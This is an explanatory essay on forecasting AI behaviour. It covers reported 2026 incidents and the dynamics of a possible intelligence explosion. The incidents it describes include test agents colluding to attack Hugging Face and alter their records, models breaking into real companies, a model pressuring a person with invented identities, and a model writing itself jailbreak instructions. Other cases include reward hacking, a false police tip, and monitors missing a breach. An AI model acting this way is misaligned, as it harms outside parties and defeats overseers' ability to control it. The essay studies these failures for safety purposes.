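Forecasters can also skip the theory and estimate what score the best model will get by a certain date. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to do this. They greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, expecting the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition problems by June 2022, when the actual figure was 50.3 per cent. They also slightly overestimated one kind of reliability, the ability to recognise images that someone had altered to fool the model, predicting 70.4 per cent against an actual 66.6.

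In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 2.3 per cent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, and 8.6 per cent among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute's newer expert panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. When researchers introduced the test in 2025, the leading models solved none of its hard problems. The panel's median forecast for those problems in 2026 was 14 per cent, but a model scored 33 per cent.

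Earlier forecasters overestimated progress, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. But the recent underestimates are a bad sign for anyone planning safeguards. A company that expects a 14 per cent success rate may build defences adequate for a system of that ability, then find itself testing a much stronger one. Even if the company forecast the hacking score perfectly, it would not know whether the model would confine its hacking to the test.

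### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask it billions. If the model doesn't fail in 1,000 independent trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 30,000 failures in ten million conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked out a way to get more from a small test. They don't merely record whether the model misbehaved. For each question they estimate p, the probability that it would produce the bad behaviour if someone asked it many times. Most questions have a tiny p, but it varies widely, and the highest values follow a pattern. The researchers convert each p to a score:

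ψ = −log(−log p)

At high risk scores, the logarithm of the share of questions that score above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores in their sample and extend it to predict how risky the worst question will be in a much larger sample.

Suppose one question in 10 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, one in 100 has at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². Each time the questions become ten times rarer, the exponent halves and ψ changes by a constant amount. If this trend continues, one question in 10,000 should have a p of at least 10 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least about 32 per cent. A developer who tested 1,000 questions and found none with a p above 1 per cent can therefore expect one question in 100,000 to produce the behaviour about a third of the time.

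Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking power-seeking actions. They forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had sampled. For the riskiest question, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. That is a wide margin, but developers can sometimes still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure will be rare or happen every week.

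The method requires someone to identify the bad behaviour first. It also relies on the test questions being drawn from the same mixture as the questions people will ask later. OpenAI concedes on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and proposes looking for them afterwards in users' reactions. In 2026, however, several companies found unforeseen behaviour through their own tests before release.

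### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

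People had predicted this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) classes much of it as reward hacking and mentions a boat-racing program from a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on the model o1 describes a closer precedent, a hacking exercise in which the target was broken and the model got the flag it was meant to find from the system hosting the exercise. Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion between AI systems among the main dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

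Nobody seems to have predicted this event, and even people who knew it had happened misjudged it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she got wrong before she began investigating it for METR. She had pictured a few agents breaking out separately, and did not expect over a thousand to cooperate or to use several places to exchange messages. She was also surprised that some risked failing their own task to help the group, and that they tried to alter the records of what they had done.

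The fifth mistake was about motive. Cotra assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. But the agents had already found a general way to work out the flags. They believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. OpenAI's account puts somewhat more emphasis on the search for answers, and still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

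Much of the behaviour had causes that OpenAI could have found beforehand. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had reinforced them. It believes that the agents sent unauthorised messages because it had trained them to work together, and they generalised this useful skill to a setting where it was unwanted.

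OpenAI had warnings as well. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. When a security team dealt with a related fault on 5 July, its leaders did not know how significant the messages were.

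Some of what happened was much harder to foresee. The agents used software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand. But OpenAI could have monitored for a breach without knowing how one would happen. It had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it did not run them on this test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had learned from the incident, so the July system might have done less well. The company also found in a later test that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

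Even with precautions of this kind, OpenAI could at most have predicted that some agents would take part, not which ones. Some agents that found the message board wrote that the attack was unethical and left. One hesitated because it saw that the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

### The breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total. The models were doing exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had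 left the internet available.

The three models reacted differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after convincing itself that everything around it was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real company.

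In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and was somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop. After a longer inquiry, it changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. When researchers restarted the research model from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

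The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but it did not anticipate these cases in its tests before release. In particular, it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

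Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the risk was not spread evenly across runs. If it had been, a test of 1,000 runs would have shown nothing about 96 per cent of the time. When Anthropic later built an exercise with the features of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of runs, so a short test would have revealed the problem if someone had thought of building it. Two newer models did the same in roughly 30 per cent of runs, although Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

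The ordinary precaution was to disconnect the machines from the internet and check that nobody had reconnected them, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all the breaches. Monitoring might have been less dependable, because one of the monitors Anthropic tested afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. After reading the model's reasoning, that monitor also concluded that the environment was simulated.

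The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also lists a Meta model that hacked one company and a Google model that hacked three, all during tests run by Irregular. Models from four developers did such things within months of each other, so it is hard to blame one company's training. Three of the four developers had also used Irregular for testing.

### OpenAI's reports in September

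On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour it had found during training or testing. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes two of them. In one, an agent needed a citation for some files and uploaded them to the internet without asking the user. In the other, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal limits. The instructions resembled a jailbreak, a message people write to get a chatbot to break its rules.

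The upload is a familiar kind of mistake. The agent fulfilled the request in a way the user would probably have refused, and a developer can prevent this by making the agent ask before it sends anything out. The notes are stranger because they combine two things developers had considered separately. Developers had long expected users to write jailbreaks, and many had worried about agents passing instructions to each other, but here a model wrote a jailbreak to itself. That would be easy to miss, since a filter that checks only users' messages wouldn't cover the model's notes. OpenAI's checks did catch it before the company released that model.

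### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic published more cases on 9 October. The best known involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The site marked the message as spam, and the detectives never received it.

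According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. People have described this kind of gap in a specification since Wiener. Nobody could have known that the model would come across a murder case, but it was easy to foresee that a program visiting random web pages would find forms. Forbidding it to submit them, or giving it saved copies of the pages, would have been enough to prevent the false tip.

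Anthropic found the message on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. No harm seems to have followed, but that was because of a spam filter Anthropic did not control.

In another case, testers gave an unreleased model a practice version of a government homicide form. Several times, when the practice form failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Mint also describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to identify where a photograph was taken. After the test restricted its use of the web page, the model took map data from a local government's server. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it can't complete the task as given. After the July incidents, a developer could have predicted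 more persistence, but probably not that a model would submit a real homicide form.

On 23 October, Anthropic described a more serious example from the summer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it very hard to get the model to drop this plan, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people. Someone who expected the model to attack only computers would not have foreseen this, though human hackers have long used fraud.

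### Did the agents have goals of their own?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October that developers do not know how to prevent AI systems from "developing goals of their own". He said they also lack the safeguards to stop systems from acting on such goals, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

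The Anthropic cases only partly support this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had a final goal beyond the task they had been given, and it saw no attempt to evade oversight. But developers failed to predict how much harm the models would do to complete the task.

The Hugging Face agents fit Coxon's description better. Some stopped doing what would help with their own task and began collecting access and information for the group, and one noted that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. No developer had given them that aim. But the aim grew out of the task, since the group had formed to pass the test, and it isn't clear whether it would have lasted after the test ended. Even a goal that an agent picks up from other agents for a few days is a problem for anyone who approved the agent based on its instructions.

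Several of these agents recognised in their reasoning that they were doing wrong. Developers had evidently taught them something about what was allowed, but the training had not made them reliably act on it.

### Security lapses and poor metrics

Many critics in the industry think that talk of runaway goals distracts from bad engineering. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security specialist McKerchar calls the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker. He argues that the basic methods of the last three decades still decide how such cases end. The record supports him on prevention, since in almost every incident somebody had left out an obvious safeguard, such as a disconnected network, a monitor or a rule about forms.

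That doesn't explain why the agents tried. Stronger access controls would have stopped them, but most office software doesn't look for ways around access controls. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, part of the reason is that hacking tests favour models that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, and developers run such tests many thousands of times. On this view, developers were encouraging the behaviour and should have expected some of it to appear outside the tests. This explains the false police tip less well, because Haiku 4.5 was not taking a hacking test.

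In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that reinforcement learning pushes models towards narrow numerical targets, such as the share of tasks completed, and so teaches them to cheat, hide things and flatter. He compares the result to a car with a fine engine and no working brakes. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He recommends using models for specific fields, with simpler measures chosen carefully for each.

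OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating, which is strong evidence for Acemoglu's diagnosis. His remedy is less convincing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their task even though it was narrow and had a precise measure of success. Training models on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, has also led to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

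He also writes that each new target may distort a model's general performance "often in unforeseeable ways". If so, developers can predict that poor metrics will cause trouble but not what the trouble will be, and Coxon could agree. He and Coxon differ mostly about whether better training and monitoring would be enough. The incidents can't show which of them is right, because in most of them the developers had not used the training and monitoring they already had.

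### The incidents that companies disclose

Any lessons from these cases come from a sample selected mostly by the developers. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not disclose an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for programmers. Google confirmed its model's three hacks only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

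Companies also miss incidents they are looking for. Anthropic's first search overlooked a fourth breach, from January 2026, because it did not cover all the relevant records. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its original report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to Mint, an expert quoted by Reuters suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed.

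Independent investigators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning. Because of the volume, they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. METR also admits that its effort not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions.

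The sample can also make failures look more common than they are. When an agent reports that a task is impossible and stops, the run doesn't make the news, and companies have little reason to publish it. Hacking tests are also unusual, because testers ask for behaviour that would be forbidden elsewhere and switch off some safeguards to measure it. The cases show that such failures happen and what they look like, but nobody can calculate from them how often an ordinary user's assistant will do something similar.

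The Philadelphia tip, the Hugging Face attack and the first Anthropic breaches all happened by July 2026, and the public learned of them over the following three months because companies had started to look. The string of announcements that autumn therefore doesn't prove that models were getting worse.

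## What is uncertain about an intelligence explosion

People designed the models that surprised their developers in 2026, but AI systems did a growing share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

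If AI takes over all of this work, progress might speed up until advances that now take years take months, or it might speed up for a while and then slow down. Designers would want to know which to expect, and whether the resulting systems would still pursue what people originally intended.

### The growth model

Economists who study how research produces growth use a simple formula, which several researchers have applied to AI. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

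growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

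While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, a company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

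| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | about 3 weeks | 26 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | about 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Depending on r, that could take two years or a generation. Someone who watched only the first doubling could not tell the three cases apart.

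### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1.

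Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone makes training more efficient. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The result therefore depends much less on λ than on r staying near 1.4.

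It may not stay there, or may never have been there. Companies greatly increased their computing power in the years the data cover, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help much more on large computers than on small ones. Counting gains that needed bigger computers as software gains makes an estimate too high for a period in which the computers stay the same. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better use of tools, which makes r look too low. The count of researchers is also rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area.

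Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such formulas on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

They still take the idea seriously because they estimate that the AI workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion word fragments a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one working day. That output would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. It also doesn't account for whether so many researchers would have enough computers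 left for their experiments.

### A simulation with two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides software progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. In the simple model, by contrast, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year students could do better research than the best scientist in the field, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

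An intelligence explosion needs progress in both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the research instantly, while people still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. Research then goes ten times as fast, and making the AI more efficient can't speed it up further. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work. Tadepalli proves that in his model an explosion requires the returns to exceed 1 for both kinds of progress.

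His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, the ratio of the growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) to that of research staff (about 2.4-fold). For capability it is 3.45, which he derives from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. He calculates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. The test's designers chose those tasks, so their lengths may be a poor guide to how work is divided between short and long tasks in a real laboratory.

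All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew values for them at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. The capability condition alone held in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

He warns that 49 per cent is the share of draws that produce an intelligence explosion, not the probability of one. He chose the ranges for those draws to cover the published evidence, and the result depends on his assumptions. He holds the number of computers and human researchers fixed. He leaves out the computing that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look easier than it is. He also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, and he counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency. Those two choices probably make an explosion look harder.

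The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Estimates of that rate vary widely. One estimate, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, is a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Dividing this by the growth in staff gives returns of about 1.4. Another estimate, which counts only the improvements that would have helped at any scale of computing, is about 9 per cent a year, with returns of about 0.1.

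An explosion in this simulation also need not be fast, because Tadepalli counts any draw in which growth eventually keeps accelerating, however gently. In the simple model with λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take 49 months if r is 1.07 and 60 months if r is 1. Draws just above and just below the threshold therefore give nearly the same growth over the next four years.

### How short a generation can get

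At r = 1.5, the doublings in the simple model shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 29 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces this absurd result to the formula's assumption that each improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

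If each generation of AI takes at least three months to build, a company gets at most four a year. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the total after any number of years is finite, however large the steps become. To reach infinity by a certain date, generation times must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit before it. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinite speed after four years. This schedule would eventually require designing and manufacturing a new chip in an afternoon, which nobody can do.

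Growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, and Ord thinks this is the more likely form of an explosion. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data in some fields, so the result could fall far short of a perfect reasoner.

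These uncertainties don't make an explosion safe. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, people would face ten years of progress at today's pace every year.

Ord also points out that whether progress is accelerating may depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Nobody has agreed on a natural scale for intelligence, so people can disagree about whether the same systems show an explosion under way.

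### What researchers and sceptics expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

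Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen sceptical predictions fail first-hand. Each group has reasons to lean the way it does. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers.

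El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more strongly against an intelligence explosion. He writes that no system had ever shown sustained self-improvement without people, and that people had invented every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He also argues that returns are diminishing. Spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

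The MMLU comparison is weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also stresses that progress has followed a smooth curve with no sudden acceleration. The growth model predicts such a curve while people do most of the research, whether r is 0.7 or 1.5.

Part of his case is now out of date. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that autonomously found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and an automated pipeline that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop. But neither result is a new kind of AI design, which he said no model had produced.

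The failures of recent agents give sceptics better support. GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also cite a paper by Whitfill and others, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which reports that agents often write code that passes a standard benchmark's automatic tests but that the software's maintainers would reject. A company's figure for how much code AI writes may therefore overstate how much research AI does.

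The need for computing power may be the strongest reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Researchers usually test ideas on small models before training a large, expensive one. If these test models must grow as the largest models do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether the test models must grow this way. Training runs can also take three months or more, and an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for them, unless it finds ways to improve a model without retraining it.

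### Approving a successor

Even a slow intelligence explosion would involve AI systems designing other AI systems. By Vinge's Principle, each designer would have to approve its successor on general grounds, without predicting exactly what it would do.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes how a designer might reason about a successor without knowing its specific actions. The designer refers to those actions only in general terms, such as "every action it takes". For example, if a chess program picks each move from a list of legal moves, its programmer can prove that every move will be legal without knowing which moves it will play. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares ask how a system could reason reliably in this way about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

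Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied a precise form of the question in 2013. A tiling agent builds an agent like itself, which builds another, in a repeating pattern like the tiles on a floor. In the simplest design, an agent does something only after proving from a fixed set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust between such agents means being able to prove that whatever conclusions the later ones reach are true. The attempt fails as follows:

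1. The first agent considers building a second agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
2. It doesn't know what the second agent will do, but it knows that T will prove each of those actions safe.
3. To conclude that the actions really are safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S itself.
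5. The first agent would therefore have to prove each action safe separately, and it can't do that without knowing what the actions are.

This is the Löbian obstacle. If T proved the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones.

One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can approve only an agent with even weaker axioms. A line of agents that starts with 100 such extra axioms runs out of them after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the problem in simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

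The obstacle is much smaller for human designers. They believe that ordinary arithmetic is reliable, though they can't prove it from arithmetic alone, and they can approve an agent on that basis. They can also keep the proof checker outside the system, where no generation is allowed to alter it. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that people can prove properties of a self-modifying system if every change it makes to itself has to come with a proof. This works for properties that someone has stated precisely, such as never opening a certain file.

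The obstacle shows that trust in an unlimited series of successors is hard to justify, even for an ideal reasoner that makes no mistakes. It doesn't imply that today's companies will fail, because they choose successors by training and testing models rather than by proof.

### Whether a goal survives many generations

A system might also change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that this ability is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current goal.

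Suppose a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games and can rewrite its goal so that every finished game counts as a win. If it evaluated the change by the new goal, it would predict success in every game and make the change. But the change is a mistake by the current goal, because playing well would no longer affect whether the program met its goal, and it would win fewer real games.

An agent that meets both conditions protects its goal whether or not the goal is right, so designers would have to get the goal right before the series begins. Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the systems after it. This might be difficult if the system builds its successors by training neural networks, because it can't write its goal into their weights, just as its own developers couldn't. The successor's goal might then differ both from that system's goal and from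 what people want.

Suppose a property people care about passes from each generation of AI to the next with a probability of 0.99. If each step is independent, the probability that the property survives 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and the probability that it survives 100 is about 0.37. A method that almost always works for one generation can therefore easily fail somewhere in a long series.

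Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 1 per cent might stand for doubt about whether the method works at all. If there is a 99 per cent chance that it works every time and a 1 per cent chance that it never does, the property has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. The risk could also rise as systems become harder to check. If it starts at 1 per cent and grows by a tenth of its value with each generation, the chance of surviving 20 generations is 56 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the risk stays constant.

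Repairs change the answer even more. Suppose that when a generation lacks the property, people have a 50 per cent chance of noticing and restoring it in the next. Then the chance that a given generation has the property settles at about 98 per cent, however long the series lasts. But a system that has lost the property may hide the loss or resist the repair, which could bring the chance of restoring it close to zero.

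The figure of 0.99 is also invented. To be 95 per cent confident that the real failure rate is below 1 per cent, someone would need to watch about 300 independent handovers without seeing a failure. Ord's generation time also matters, because the property has fewer chances to get lost in an explosion with a few large steps than in one with many small steps, although each successor then differs more from the system that approved it.

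### What people could find out beforehand

Experiments and company records could settle a good deal of this before any explosion begins, though probably not all of it.

| Uncertain now | What could reduce the uncertainty beforehand | What might remain until the event |
|---|---|---|
| Current returns to research | Records of how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How long r stays above 1 |
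| Speed of efficiency progress | Regular measurements of what it costs to reach a fixed score with leading models | Whether AI finds improvements of a different kind |
| Need for computing in experiments | Trials that give similar research teams different amounts of computing | Whether better researchers need fewer experiments |
| Generation time | Company records of how long each stage takes | The shortest time that AI can achieve |
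| Survival of a goal | Models that train successors over many generations, with tests of each one | Whether the results hold for systems smarter than the testers |
| The ceiling | Very little beyond broad physical limits | Where progress levels off |

Most of the records in the middle column already exist or would be easy to keep, but they belong to the companies. Anthropic, for example, has rated how far AI automates 378 kinds of research task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. Tadepalli could not use this work because Anthropic published only the totals. In his simulation, learning the true speed of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

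The experiments on goals would have to follow several generations of models, since testing one generation may reveal little about the next. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding tests and its potential for further improvement. A developer who keeps only the highest scorer may therefore discard the agent whose descendants would have done best. Something similar could easily be true of safety, with a well-behaved model producing badly behaved successors.

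### Whether any of this uncertainty is irreducible

Ord gives a mathematical argument that research can't remove all the uncertainty. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the returns at every future level of software. Measurements over a limited period can't establish these, because returns could later rise or fall. He still treats a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

This is correct about whether software would double forever, but designers only need to know whether it will double ten times in the next three years. Each doubling also provides evidence about the next.

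The evidence may come too late to be useful. In the example with a first doubling of six months, three doublings take about 15 months if r is 1.5, 18 months if it is 1, and 25 months if it is 0.7. Telling 15 months from 18 would be hard with present measurements, since published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. By the time the difference was clear, a company at r = 1.5 would have less than a year left before the tenth doubling. This uncertainty is partly due to a lack of measurement, and better measurement would give an earlier warning.

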